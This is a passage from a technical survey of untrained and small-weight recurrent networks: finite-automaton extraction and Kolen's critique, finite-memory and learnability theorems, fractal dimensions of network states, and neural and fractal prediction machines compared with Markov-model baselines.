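Kolen's second objection concerns the extraction of finite automata from networks, and he developed it in two companion papers, *Recurrent Networks: State Machines or Iterated Function Systems?* and *Fool's Gold*. Tiňo and colleagues summarise two problems. First, an extracted machine can be nondeterministic, meaning that the same state and symbol can lead to different next states, because the next state depends on exactly where in a region the network is. Second, a trivial change in how the analyst observes the states can change how complex the extracted machine appears.

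Both problems arise even in the one-unit example, r' = 0.5r + 0.5x. Suppose an analyst calls states below some cut "low" and states above it "high".

- With the cut at 0.5, the result is an automaton with two states, one for each possible latest symbol.
- With the cut at 0.3, the machine is nondeterministic. The states 0.5 and 0.75 are both high, but reading a 0 takes the first to 0.25, which is low, and the second to 0.375, which is high. Dividing the regions further until every transition is unique gives an automaton with six states.
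- With the cut at an irrational number such as 1/√2, the dividing never ends, and no finite automaton reproduces the sequence of lows and highs exactly.

The unit is the same in all three cases and has learned nothing. Whether the extracted machine has two states or six depends on both the unit and the cut, so it is hard to treat the size of an extracted automaton as a property of the network. Kolen describes the complexity of such machines as illusory. The objection is weaker when the analyst only wants an approximation, because a machine that remembers enough recent symbols approximates a contracting network wherever the cut falls. But such a machine could also be built before training.

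Tiňo and colleagues accept much of this criticism, including the point that a compact finite-state summary of a network may be questionable, but they argue that the clusters are still meaningful as the prediction contexts of a Markov model. They propose keeping the network's continuous dynamics and using the clusters only to estimate the next symbol, as their neural prediction machines do. This avoids the nondeterminism because the network itself computes each new state. The method still assumes that all states in a cluster have the same next-symbol probabilities, and the analyst still chooses the number of clusters.

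Most of this reply is compatible with what Kolen wrote. He denied that clusters give insight into "task-dependent information processing", and a Markov context in an untrained network does not depend on the task. Tiňo and colleagues call the clusters meaningful because histories with the same recent symbols often continue in the same way, which is true of many sequences regardless of learning. The two sides disagree about method, since Kolen concluded that cluster analysis of recurrent networks is not justified, while Tiňo and colleagues still use it and ask for a comparison with the same network before training.

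## What small-weight networks can compute, and the fractal shape of their states

An untrained network that groups histories by suffix is limited in what it can compute. If older symbols leave almost no trace in the state, a readout of ordinary sensitivity can't use them. Hammer and Tiňo made this limit exact using definite memory machines, whose output depends only on the last L symbols for some fixed L. Markov models of order L and VLMMs of maximum depth L are both definite memory machines, because neither uses more than the last L symbols.

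### Replacing the network with a table

Their theorem requires every fixed-input map to be a contraction, with a coefficient of at most C, on a bounded state space, and the readout to be Lipschitz, meaning that it magnifies distances by at most a constant factor κ. Then for any error ε above zero, there is a definite memory machine whose output stays within ε of the network's output on every input sequence, however long.

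The proof builds the machine out of the copy of the network that starts in a fixed state and reads only the last L symbols. The copy's output is within κ C^L D of the full network's, where D is again the diameter of the state space, and this is at most ε as soon as

L ≥ log( ε / (κD) ) / log C

The machine is then a table with one row for each string of L symbols, and each row holds the short copy's output for that string. An alphabet of A symbols needs A^L rows. Histories shorter than L symbols need extra rows, but on those the copy and the full network give identical outputs.

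For the 16-unit logistic network, 11 symbols were enough for an error of 0.01 in the state, and also in the output if κ = 1. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires about 4.2 more symbols, as does a readout ten times as sensitive. The coefficient has a much larger effect on the number of symbols needed, as the table shows for κD = 4 and a four-symbol alphabet.

| C | L for ε = 0.1 | L for ε = 0.01 | Rows in the table for ε = 0.01 |
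|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 0.58 | 7 | 11 | 4.2 million |
| 0.9 | 36 | 57 | about 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.99 | 368 | 597 | about 10³⁵⁹ |

The theorem holds in every row, but nobody could build the equivalent finite-memory machine in the last two. Describing a network as "equivalent to a finite-memory model" is therefore informative when its weights are small, but much less so when it only just contracts.

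Tiňo and colleagues note that the argument also holds when the inputs are real-valued vectors rather than symbols. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, later proved a related result for recurrent networks with a contractive state map, which they call stable. Feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent connections, approximate stable networks well, both in making predictions and in training by gradient descent. Stable networks also often did as well as unstable ones on benchmark tasks, so a good benchmark score is poor evidence that a recurrent network is using a long memory.

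### Building any definite memory machine

Conversely, Hammer and Tiňo prove that recurrent networks with contractive state maps can simulate every definite memory machine.

A delay line shows how a network with small weights can compute any function of the last L symbols. Suppose the network has L groups of A units each. The first group receives the current symbol, and at every step each group passes its contents to the next, multiplied by 0.5. The state then holds exactly the last L symbols, each in its own group. The largest singular value of the recurrent matrix is 0.5, so the update is a contraction. Replacing the linear units with logistic ones distorts the stored values but keeps different values distinct. Since the state has only A^L possible contents, a sufficiently flexible readout can assign the required output to each.

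Someone has to design that network. Tiňo and colleagues go further and argue that a random network with small weights will do, if it has a suitable readout. They assume that the input codes of the symbols are linearly independent, as one-hot codes are, and that the units apply a non-algebraic function such as tanh. Under these assumptions, the states that two different strings of length L lead to are different with probability 1, because they could coincide only for exceptional choices of the weights. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer can then map each state to whatever output the machine requires. If the recurrent network has at least A^L units, the states are almost surely linearly independent as well, and a linear readout is enough. (Tiňo and colleagues print L^A, here and in their learning bounds, but there are A^L strings of length L over A symbols.)

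This argument is only an outline, and "different" in it means only "not equal". In the 16-unit network, two states whose input sequences differ only in the fifth symbol from the end are typically about 0.0016 apart, so the readout would have to magnify that distance about 600 times to change the output by 1. By this argument, a linear readout over five symbols from a four-letter alphabet also needs 1,024 units, which is another practical obstacle.

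### What a contraction cannot remember

A two-state automaton can report whether a 1 has occurred anywhere in a string of 0s and 1s. It starts in the state "not yet" and moves permanently to "yes" at the first 1. No definite memory machine can do this, because its output depends only on the last L symbols, for some fixed L, and those are all zeros both in a 1 followed by L zeros and in a string of L + 1 zeros.

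The same limit appears in the network's dynamics. The network must be able to hold either "not yet" or "yes" while it reads 0s, so the map for 0 needs two separate places where the state can stay, and a contraction has only one. For the same reason, a contraction can't compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is even. It can track Reber's grammar because the last two letters determine the node.

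Larger weights remove the obstacle. A single logistic unit with the update

r' = σ( 8r + 8x − 4 )

has two stable states while x = 0, near 0.02 and 0.98. One input of 1 moves it from the lower to the upper, where it remains. Its recurrent weight is 8, twice the limit of 4 below which a logistic unit is sure to contract.

The theorem fails without the Lipschitz condition on the readout. The one-unit example r' = 0.5r + 0.5x, started at 0, is a contraction, and its state is positive if and only if a 1 has occurred. A readout that answers "yes" for every positive state therefore solves the task exactly, but it is infinitely sensitive at 0. When 20 zeros follow a single 1, the state is less than a millionth, and noise of that size would make the answer useless.

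Neural prediction machines have a milder form of this problem, because their output jumps at the border between two regions of the state space. Tiňo and colleagues extend the finite-memory result to these machines, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover a readout that jumps. In the one-unit example with the cut at 0.3, the output is "high" or "low". Some histories, read from the latest symbol backwards, match the binary digits of 0.3 for arbitrarily many symbols, so the output depends on an arbitrarily old symbol. But with random, equally likely inputs, the last ten symbols determine the output in all but about one case in a thousand. The finite-memory description of a neural prediction machine is therefore correct for nearly all histories, but not every one.

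### Why a fixed contraction coefficient helps learning

A learning guarantee relates a function's error on the training examples to its error on new ones. Suppose the task is yes/no classification of whole sequences, and the training sequences are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The standard measure of a function class's flexibility is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, then with enough training data the two errors are close for every function in the class, whatever the distribution.

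The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of general recurrent networks is infinite once sequences can be of any length. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, Koiran and Sontag derive bounds that depend on the length of the input as well as on the number of weights. An idealized device shows how length can matter. Its state starts at a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles the state and discards the integer part. If the output is the first binary digit of the state, then after j steps it is digit j + 1 of the starting number. Choosing that one number lets the device give strings of length 1, 2, 3 and so on any labels. This works because doubling magnifies differences far down in the digits, whereas a contraction shrinks them.

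A definite memory machine with memory L assigns one of two labels to each context of L symbols. There are A^L contexts, so there are 2^(A^L) different machines. Their VC dimension on sequences of at least L symbols is exactly A^L. The machines can label a set with one string from each context in every possible way, but any A^L + 1 strings include two that share a context and therefore a label.

To apply this to networks, Tiňo and colleagues use the approximation theorem with ε = 0.5. If the network's outputs are 0 or 1, a machine that stays within 0.5 of them gives the same classification after rounding. For C = 0.58 and κD = 4, the machine needs a memory of log(0.125)/log(0.58), which rounds up to four symbols, and the VC dimension is at most 256. The network's outputs must be clearly 0 or 1 before rounding, because otherwise old symbols can again change the decision.

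By Vapnik's classical bound, the probability that any function in a class of VC dimension V has training and true errors more than ε apart is at most

4 (2em/V)^V exp( −ε² m / 8 )

With V = 256, about 2.2 million training sequences are enough to keep the two errors within 0.1 of each other with 95% confidence. With a memory of 11 symbols, V is 4.2 million and the number of sequences needed rises to about 36 billion. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so the guarantee is better read as showing that, in principle, a single finite number of examples is enough for every distribution when the contraction coefficient is fixed in advance.

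Hammer and Tiňo prove the principle more generally. They show that networks with a fixed contraction coefficient have uniform convergence of empirical distances, meaning that the average difference between any two functions in the class, measured on a sample, approaches the true average at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution. These networks are therefore learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense, whereas unrestricted recurrent networks are not if inputs and precision are arbitrary.

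Merely requiring that C be below 1 would not be enough. Coefficients closer and closer to 1 allow longer and longer memories, and the union of all these classes again has infinite VC dimension. If training decides the coefficient, one has to pay for the memory length that the trained network turns out to have. Tiňo and colleagues give a bound for this case, based on the theory of structural risk minimization. If a network with memory length i makes k errors on m training sequences, its true error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

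(1/m) [ (2 + 4 ln 2) k + 4i ln 2 + 4 ln(4/δ) + 4A^i ln( 2em/A^i ) ]

With four symbols, 10,000 sequences, 100 training errors and δ = 0.05, a memory of three symbols gives a bound of 22% on the generalization error, compared with a training error of 1%. With a memory of five symbols, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

Small weights make a network's training error a reliable estimate of its error on new sequences, but they also limit the tasks it can do, so both errors can be large. If the task depends on a symbol 50 steps back, a network with a four-symbol memory will do equally badly on the training sequences and on new ones.

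### Measuring the size of a fractal

The states of a contracting network approach the attractor of its fixed-input maps, the set K that equals the union of its own images:

K = f₁(K) ∪ f₂(K) ∪ … ∪ f_A(K)

(Tiňo and colleagues print an intersection here, but the three half-size copies in the Sierpinski triangle share no common point, so their intersection would be empty.) Such a set can be too thin to have an area and too scattered to have a length, so fractal dimensions are used to measure its size.

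For the box-counting dimension, let N(δ) be the smallest number of sets of diameter at most δ that cover K. The dimension is the limit of

log N(δ) / log(1/δ)

as δ goes to 0. If the limit doesn't exist, the largest and smallest values that the ratio keeps returning to are the upper and lower box-counting dimensions. Halving δ doubles the number of pieces needed for a line and quadruples it for a square, which gives dimensions 1 and 2. For the Sierpinski triangle, it triples the number, and the dimension is log 3/log 2, about 1.58.

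The Hausdorff dimension allows pieces of very different sizes in one cover. For a given exponent s, it uses the smallest possible sum of the pieces' diameters, each raised to the power s, as the pieces are made ever smaller. The dimension is the exponent above which this sum tends to 0 and below which it grows without limit. It never exceeds the box-counting dimensions but can be far lower. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 have box-counting dimension 1, since equal pieces can cover them only by covering the whole interval. Their Hausdorff dimension is 0, because one can list the fractions and give each a piece much smaller than the one before.

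### Entropy divided by contraction

Tiňo and Hammer asked how large the attractor is when a finite automaton produces the input, as in the grammar experiments. They represented the source as a graph with labelled arrows, in which arrows leaving the same node have different labels and a path leads from every node to every other. For a grammar with separate strings, this means joining the strings with an end marker whose arrow leads back to the start, and not resetting the network between them.

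The adjacency matrix G of this graph gives the number of arrows from each node to each other node, and ρ(G) is its largest eigenvalue. The number of different strings of length n that the source can produce grows like ρ(G)ⁿ. Tiňo and Hammer point out that log ρ(G) is the entropy of the source in the sense used for formal languages, which is the exponential rate at which the number of possible strings grows with their length.

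The upper bound on the dimension then follows from counting. Let r_max be the coefficient of the weakest contraction among the maps.

1. After n symbols, every state lies in one of roughly ρ(G)ⁿ regions, one for each possible string.
2. Each region has a diameter of at most r_maxⁿ D.
3. So roughly ρ(G)ⁿ pieces of that diameter cover the attractor, and as n grows, the ratio of logarithms approaches log ρ(G)/(−log r_max).

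For a lower bound, let r_min be a factor such that no map shrinks any distance by more than r_min. In a network, this is the smallest singular value of the recurrent matrix times the smallest slope that the units reach. If the images of the state space under different symbols don't overlap, then

log ρ(G) / (−log r_min) ≤ dimension of K ≤ log ρ(G) / (−log r_max)

and both inequalities hold for the Hausdorff and the box-counting dimensions alike. The upper bound needs only contraction. The lower bound needs the images to stay apart because overlaps can make the attractor smaller than the count of strings suggests. If two symbols had the same map, for instance, they would double the number of strings without adding a single state.

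In the simplest case, four symbols are equally likely and the graph has one node with four arrows back to itself, so ρ(G) = 4. If every map multiplies all distances by exactly 0.1, both bounds are log 4/log 10, about 0.60. At a rate of 0.25 they are log 4/log 4 = 1, and at 0.5 they are 2, which agrees with the evenly covered square in Tiňo's plot of random four-symbol sequences. When the rates differ between symbols, Tiňo and Hammer have a sharper estimate. For a one-node source, it is the exponent s at which the rates raised to the power s add up to 1, which is about 0.79 for rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25.

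The dimension of the fractal formed by a network's states depends on the source of its input as well as on the network. For Reber's grammar with an end marker, ρ(G) is about 1.83. The recurrent matrix of Kolen's two-unit network gives a contraction coefficient of at most 0.27, so with Reber strings joined end to end as input, the network's states would approach a set of dimension at most 0.46. If all six symbols could follow each other freely, the bound would be 1.37. Grammatical input can therefore lower the dimension of the fractal even in an untrained network, and a researcher who finds a low-dimensional fractal in a trained model has to rule out this explanation before crediting the training.

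These bounds depend on which strings are possible, not on how often each occurs. When Tiňo made one symbol rare, the points looked like a Sierpinski triangle, but the attractor was still the full square, with dimension 2, because that symbol could still occur. A plot of a finite sequence can therefore suggest a lower dimension than the theory gives. Describing how densely the states fill different parts of the attractor requires a multifractal analysis.

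### Testing the bounds on random networks

Tiňo and Hammer tested the bounds on networks with five logistic units, driven by four equally likely symbols. They drew the recurrent weights uniformly between −w and w, varying w from 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.01. For each value of w, they generated 1,000 networks and computed the average upper and lower bounds.

To save computing time, they assumed that the recurrent matrix stretches the state space along the axes of the individual units, and they didn't check whether the images of different symbols overlapped. Either simplification could set the bounds too high.

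Measuring actual states took more work, so they did it for fewer networks. At w = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they ran ten networks on a sequence of 10,000 symbols and estimated the box-counting dimension of the states with a standard program. The average estimates all fell between the theoretical bounds, as did the estimates for a single network that they followed through five weight ranges. A rough calculation for random matrices puts the upper bound near 0.5 at w = 0.1 and near 0.75 at w = 0.3, so the states of a five-unit network have a lower dimension than a line.

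The agreement is good evidence for the theory in this regime, including the lower bound, whose condition Tiňo and Hammer had not verified. They explain that the lower bound uses the strongest contraction in the network, which leaves some slack that can make up for a moderate overlap between images. But the regime is narrow. The networks that Tiňo and colleagues used for prediction had 16 units and weights up to 0.5, for which the estimate of C gives an upper bound of about 2.5. Ten thousand points are also few for a fractal. There are 16,384 strings of seven symbols, so the estimates reflect only the six or so coarsest levels of nesting.

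### Fractal prediction machines

If an untrained network only contributes contraction towards a separate point for each symbol, one could set the maps by hand and do without the network. Tiňo and Dorffner (2001) did this in *Predicting the future of discrete sequences from fractal representations of the past* and called the result a fractal prediction machine.

As in Jeffrey's drawings of DNA, each symbol s has its own corner t_s, but the square becomes a cube with just enough dimensions for the alphabet, such as five for the 26 letters and the blank. Its map is

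f_s(r) = k r + (1 − k) t_s

where k is at most 1/2. With k = 1/2 and symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) of a square, the string 142 takes the centre (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25), then to (0.625, 0.625) and finally to (0.8125, 0.3125). Every string that ends in 142 leads to the same small square, whose sides are 1/8 long.

Tiňo and Dorffner build the predictor in three steps:

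1. Slide a window of L symbols along the training sequence and convert each window to a point, always starting from the centre of the cube.
2. Run K-means clustering on the points, which places M centres among them and divides the cube into M regions, one around each centre.
3. Count which symbol follows the windows in each region, and turn the counts into probabilities.

Every window starts afresh, so the machine has a memory of exactly L symbols, and the theorem's approximation is exact for it. K-means puts more centres where the points are dense, which is where many windows share a long suffix. The machine therefore uses longer contexts there, as a VLMM might, but it does not check whether the extra symbols change the prediction.

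They compared it with VLMMs and fixed-order Markov models on five kinds of data.

| Data | Symbols | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, to be classified as coding or non-coding | 4 | 21 | Fixed order best, then VLMM, then fractal machine |
| The Bible, tested on part of Genesis | 27 | 30 | Fractal machine slightly ahead of VLMM, both well ahead of fixed order |
| Intensity changes of a chaotic laser | 4 | 20 | Fractal machine level with the best VLMMs, ahead of fixed order |
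| Feigenbaum sequence, from a chaotic equation | 2 | 30 | Fractal machine and VLMM level, fixed order far behind |
| Daily volatility changes of the Dow Jones index | 4 | 10 | Fractal machine ahead of VLMM |

The benefit of long contexts is clearest on the Feigenbaum sequence, which is so strictly structured that a few very long contexts predict it well. Fixed-order models with 2 to 32 contexts all had an NNL of 0.667. The fractal machine and the VLMM both reached 0.333 with five contexts and 0.083 with 23.

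The Bible result is weaker than it looks, because the test passage has only 236 characters and the VLMM's score comes from earlier work by Ron and colleagues. Tiňo and Dorffner tried for three months to build a comparable series of VLMMs and couldn't find settings that worked, whereas the fractal machines took a few days. This ease of construction was a large part of their case for fractal machines. On the laser data, some ways of setting the VLMM's thresholds led to severe overfitting, and the fractal machine has no such thresholds.

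The Dow Jones comparison used twelve successive periods with only 1,100 training symbols each. The VLMMs used contexts that were too specific and performed worse than the fixed-order models. Both versions of the fractal machine outperformed the VLMMs, but only the version that clustered by Euclidean distance, rather than by the sum of the differences along each axis, was significantly better than the fixed-order models.

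On DNA the ranking was reversed. The best fixed-order model, with 256 contexts, classified 90.0% of the sequences correctly, against 88.1% for the best VLMM and 85.5% for the best fractal machine. Almost every short string occurs in DNA, and with similar frequency, so the points cover the square nearly evenly. K-means then places its centres on a slightly irregular grid, which amounts to a fixed-order model with slightly misplaced context boundaries.

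Tiňo and colleagues later summarized this comparison by saying that fixed-order models were inferior to both of the others. That is true for the Bible, the laser and the Feigenbaum sequence, but not for DNA. A DNA study that left out fixed-order models because of this summary would be missing its strongest baseline.

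## Building a predictor from an untrained network

The clustering and counting used to build a fractal prediction machine also work on an untrained network with small weights, because its maps are contractive. Tiňo and colleagues call the resulting predictor a neural prediction machine (NPM). It keeps the network's state dynamics but replaces the readout with a table of next-symbol probabilities, with one row for each region of the state space. They extracted NPMs from networks before and after training and compared both with Markov models to find out how much of a trained network's performance comes from training.

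### Extracting the predictor

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For a training sequence over an alphabet of A symbols, the steps are:

1. Set the network to its initial state, run it over the training sequence and record the state after every symbol.
2. Run K-means clustering on the recorded states with M centres. This divides the state space into M regions, each made up of the points that are closer to its centre than to any other.
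3. Reset the network and run it over the training sequence again. Whenever the state lies in region i and the next symbol is a, add one to the count N(i, a).
4. Turn the counts into probabilities:

P(a | region i) = ( γ + N(i, a) ) / ( γA + Σ_b N(i, b) )

5. To predict a test sequence that continues the training sequence, start from the state that the network reached at the end of training. Update the state with each new symbol, find the region it lies in and read off that region's probabilities.

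The constant γ has the same effect as having already seen every symbol γ times in every region. Tiňo and colleagues set it to 1/A. Suppose the alphabet has four symbols, so γ is 0.25, and the network visits a region seven times, with symbol 1 coming next six times and symbol 3 once. The four symbols then have probabilities 0.781, 0.031, 0.156 and 0.031. Without γ, symbols 2 and 4 would have probability 0, and a single occurrence of either after that region in the test sequence would make the NNL infinite.

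The analyst's main choice is the number of regions, M, and the one-unit network r' = 0.5r + 0.5x shows its effect. If the input repeats 0, 1, 1 forever, the state settles into a cycle of about 0.43 after the 0, 0.71 after the first 1 and 0.86 after the second. With M = 3, each value has its own region and the NPM predicts almost perfectly. With M = 2, K-means puts 0.71 and 0.86 in one region because they are closest together. The next symbol after that region is a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, so the NNL is about 0.67. Grouping 0.43 with 0.71 would have kept the prediction almost perfect, since a 1 follows both, but K-means groups states by distance and doesn't use the next symbol.

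### How the regions resemble contexts of variable length

K-means gives an NPM contexts of varying length, as it does a fractal prediction machine. It works by reducing the total squared distance between the states and their nearest centres, so it tends to place more centres where a frequent long suffix has crowded many states together. Elsewhere, a single region may cover all the histories that end in one symbol.

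How much the context length varies depends on how strongly the network contracts. Splitting a region by one more symbol reduces the K-means error roughly in proportion to the number of states in the region and to the square of the distance between the states that the symbol separates. In an untrained 16-unit network with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, each additional shared symbol reduces typical distances by a factor of about four, and their squares by about 16. A three-symbol context therefore has to be about 16 times as frequent as a two-symbol one before splitting it helps K-means as much. With hand-set maps that halve distances, the factor is four. So an untrained NPM may be closer to a fixed-order model than the comparison with VLMMs suggests, unless some strings are far more frequent than others.

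An NPM differs from a VLMM mainly in how it forms contexts. Tiňo and colleagues describe VLMM construction as supervised because it lengthens a context only if doing so changes the next-symbol probabilities. The NPM forms its regions unsupervised, based only on how often the network visits each part of the state space.

The two-symbol source that Ron and colleagues used shows the drawback. A VLMM needs only the contexts 1, 00 and 10 to model it. All four two-symbol strings are equally frequent, so K-means is unlikely to split the states that follow a 0 without also splitting those that follow a 1. It therefore takes four regions to get the useful split, and the counts for states that follow a 1 are spread over two regions with the same true probabilities.

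Ignoring the next symbol also keeps K-means from lengthening a context because of a chance fluctuation in a few next-symbol counts, as a VLMM can. The probabilities in step 4 can still overfit when a region has few visits. Despite the smoothing, Tiňo and colleagues observed slight overfitting in both VLMMs and NPMs with many contexts.

### The design of the experiments

The comparison covered two symbol sequences, one from a laser and one from an artificial language. For each of them, Tiňo and colleagues measured the NNL of five kinds of predictor on a test sequence:

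- fixed-order Markov models
- VLMMs
- NPMs extracted from untrained networks
- trained networks with their own outputs
- NPMs extracted from trained networks

The Markov models and the NPMs had up to 300 contexts or regions. Results for the networks are averages over ten runs.

They tried Elman networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. Networks with 4 or 8 units could not consistently match the VLMMs after training, and 32 units did not do significantly better than 16, so they report the results for 16. The weights started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

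Tiňo and colleagues first trained the networks with real-time recurrent learning, a gradient method that can adjust the weights after every symbol. It needed thousands of passes through the training sequence. An extended Kalman filter gave slightly better results in far fewer passes. It treats the network's 404 weights and thresholds as unknown quantities to estimate, and maintains a 404 × 404 matrix of uncertainties, which it uses to give each weight its own step size. This takes much more computation per symbol. The published results all come from the Kalman filter, so the baselines were compared with networks trained by the best method the researchers had found.

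They monitored the scores on the test sequence during training and chose the training settings that gave the best overall network performance. They describe no separate validation sequence, so the trained networks' scores may be slightly too good, which would exaggerate the benefit of training.

### The laser sequence

The first data set records the intensity of a laser in a chaotic regime. Chaotic systems alternate between stretches that are easy to predict and sudden events that are hard to predict without a long memory, so a predictor benefits from contexts of different lengths. Tiňo and colleagues took 10,000 differences between successive intensities and replaced each with one of four symbols, for a large rise, small rise, large fall or small fall. They used the first 8,000 symbols for training and the remaining 2,000 for testing.

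The table gives results for the laser and for the recursive language, which the next subsection describes. The reference value for the language is an estimate of the best possible score.

| Predictor | Laser NNL | Recursive language NNL |
|---|---|---|
| Best VLMM | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| NPM from untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network, own outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| NPM from trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
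| Reference value | – | 0.477 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained NPM did better than the best VLMM, and VLMMs did better than fixed-order Markov models. Training lowered the NNL by 0.03 compared with the untrained NPM. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct next symbol was about 76% for the VLMM, 79% for the untrained NPM and 82% for the trained network. Uniform guessing has an NNL of 1, so the untrained NPM improved on it by 0.83 and the trained network by 0.86.

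The trained network's outputs and the NPM extracted from it had the same score, so once the state dynamics were trained, the learned readout did no better than counting. Comparing the NPMs extracted before and after training is the fairest measure of what training added, because both use the same kind of readout.

The ten runs used different random starting weights but the same 2,000 test symbols. Averaging them therefore reduces the effect of the initial weights, but does not show how the gap of 0.03 might change on another recording of the laser.

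### The recursive language

The artificial language has the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three rules generate its strings:

R → 1R3

R → 2R4

R → nothing

Each application of the first two rules adds a pair of symbols around the middle. Every 1 in the first half has a matching 3 in the second half, and every 2 has a matching 4, in reverse order, as in 13, 1243 and 122443. Tiňo and colleagues generated 1,000 random strings for training and 1,000 for testing, then joined each set into one sequence, giving 6,156 symbols for training and 6,192 for testing. About 34.5% of the strings had two symbols, 20.6% had four, 13.6% had six and 10.3% had eight. Each even length from 10 to 20 accounted for 3.5%.

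They expected training to matter here because finite-memory models are badly suited to recursion. After a 3 or a 4, the correct prediction depends on which opening symbols are still unclosed. If the last three symbols are 1, 1, 3, then the 3 has closed the second 1 and the next symbol must be another 3. After 2, 1, 3, the next symbol must be a 4, to close the 2. After 4, 1, 3, the string is complete, and a new one begins with a 1 or a 2.

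After j closing symbols in a row, a predictor needs the last 2j + 1 symbols to be certain what can follow. No string is longer than 20 symbols, so a table of 21-symbol contexts would be enough in principle. But ten closing symbols can come in 1,024 different orders, and only about 35 of the training strings are long enough to contain ten.

#### Where the reference value comes from

Tiňo and colleagues calculated 0.477 from the number of symbols that a predictor has to guess. For a string of length 2n:

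1. The first symbol is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which costs log₄ 2 = 0.5.
2. After an opening symbol, there are three possibilities, because the string may continue with a 1, continue with a 2 or start closing. This applies to the remaining n − 1 opening symbols and to the first closing symbol. If each possibility has a probability of one third, each of these n symbols costs log₄ 3, or about 0.792.
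3. The remaining n − 1 closing symbols follow from the first half and cost nothing.

The total for the string is 0.5 + 0.792n. The 1,000 test strings contain 6,192 symbols, so the mean length is 6.192 and the mean n is 3.096. The NNL is therefore

(0.5 + 0.792 × 3.096) / 6.192 ≈ 0.477

This is not a strict minimum, because step 2 uses a guess of one third. A predictor could instead use the length distribution to work out how likely a string is to start closing after a given number of opening symbols. The probabilities after one, two, three and four opening symbols are 34%, 31%, 30% and 33%, so one third is nearly right. The probability falls to 17% after five and is 100% after ten, because no string has more than ten opening symbols.

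A predictor that used these probabilities would have an NNL of about 0.468 for strings with the published length distribution, compared with 0.476 if it always guessed one third. The true minimum is therefore about 0.01 below the reference value, which is small compared with the differences between the models. Cernansky's page *Download* includes a program that generates simple languages and estimates their entropy by Monte Carlo simulation, averaging over many random strings. This is another way to estimate the minimum without assuming a one-in-three guess.

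#### What the scores imply about memory

The same length distribution gives the best possible score for a predictor that can use only the last few symbols. The values in the table assume that 1 and 2 are equally likely in the first half of each string and that the predictor uses exact probabilities rather than estimates from limited data.

| Symbols the predictor can use | Best possible NNL |
|---|---|
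| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.56 |

The untrained NPM's score of 0.68 is slightly worse than the best possible score with a five-symbol memory. This fits the estimate that small weights make it hard for K-means to separate deeper contexts, although errors in the estimated probabilities also raise the score. To score 0.62, the VLMM must have used more than five symbols in at least some contexts. The trained networks scored 0.51 to 0.52, so they must have used more than nine symbols.

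Training lowered the NPM's score by 0.17, more than four fifths of the distance from the untrained NPM to the reference value. The trained NPM's score was 0.11 lower than that of the best VLMM. The trained networks still scored above the reference value, as one would expect if they lost track of the longest strings.

The number of regions also mattered less after training. The trained NPMs reached 0.51 with 20 to 140 regions, and adding more did not improve them as it did the untrained networks that Tiňo and colleagues studied. When states are sorted by suffix, splitting the regions further adds memory. The trained states apparently needed fewer distinctions for prediction, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell how the states were arranged.

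### VLMMs and untrained NPMs as null models

Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a trained recurrent network with variable-length Markov models (VLMMs) and with neural prediction machines (NPMs) extracted before training. They call these the "null" base models, which show the performance to expect if training has contributed nothing. In their later overview of networks with feedback, they add that there is no point in training a network that can't beat an NPM from its untrained version. They also criticize Christiansen and Chater for comparing trained networks with fixed-order Markov models, which are often weaker than VLMMs.

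The results are a good reason to use both baselines. The untrained NPM was stronger on the laser sequence, and the VLMM was stronger on the recursive language. Comparing only with the VLMM would make the benefit of training on the laser sequence appear to be 0.06 instead of 0.03, and comparing only with the untrained NPM would make the benefit on the language appear to be 0.17 instead of 0.11. Reporting only the weaker baseline therefore overstates the benefit of training by 50 to 100 per cent in these experiments.

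An NPM built from an untrained network is still fitted to data. With 300 regions and four symbols, it has 900 free probabilities, and its centres have another 4,800 coordinates, whereas the whole trained network has 404 weights and thresholds. An untrained network with its own random readout would score close to 1, since its four outputs are all roughly equal. The score of 0.17 on the laser therefore comes from the fixed dynamics together with a large amount of counting. The NPM is still a reasonable baseline for testing whether training the input and recurrent weights improves on leaving them random, given a readout fitted to the same data, but its score does not show that the untrained network had already learned the laser's behaviour.

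A trained network with 404 parameters that only matches its untrained NPM is still a much more compact predictor and may need less data to estimate. The advice not to train such a network therefore goes too far, although it is sound if the aim is to show that training found structure that the random dynamics lacked.

Two sequences are also little evidence for a rule about recurrent networks in general, particularly since Tiňo and colleagues chose one to suit finite-memory predictors and the other to defeat them. In a 2007 article listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková extracted NPMs from Elman networks on other data sets with recursive language structures, using whole words as symbols. Before training, the prediction states again corresponded approximately to those of VLMMs. Tiňo and Dorffner's comparisons on five data sets mostly support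 the method of clustering and counting, but they set their maps by hand.

A broader test would use many sources with known properties. Marzen and Crutchfield's *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* does this for other predictors, using a large collection of finite automata that generate random sequences. It compares generalized linear models, random recurrent networks with trained readouts, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have gates that control what they retain. Testing an untrained NPM and a VLMM on the same collection would show for which kinds of source the NPM is a strong baseline and for which the VLMM is better.

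The guarantee of contraction also holds only up to about 48 units, unless the starting weights shrink as the network grows. The number of random units can change the strength of the baseline. Čerňanský and Tiňo (2007), in *Comparison of Echo State Networks with Simple Recurrent Networks*, report that when only the readout of a random network is trained, the number of units plays a role similar to the number of contexts in a VLMM. A large trained network therefore needs an untrained baseline of the same size, since a 16-unit baseline could make the benefit of training look greater than it is.

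## Echo state networks, where only the readout is trained

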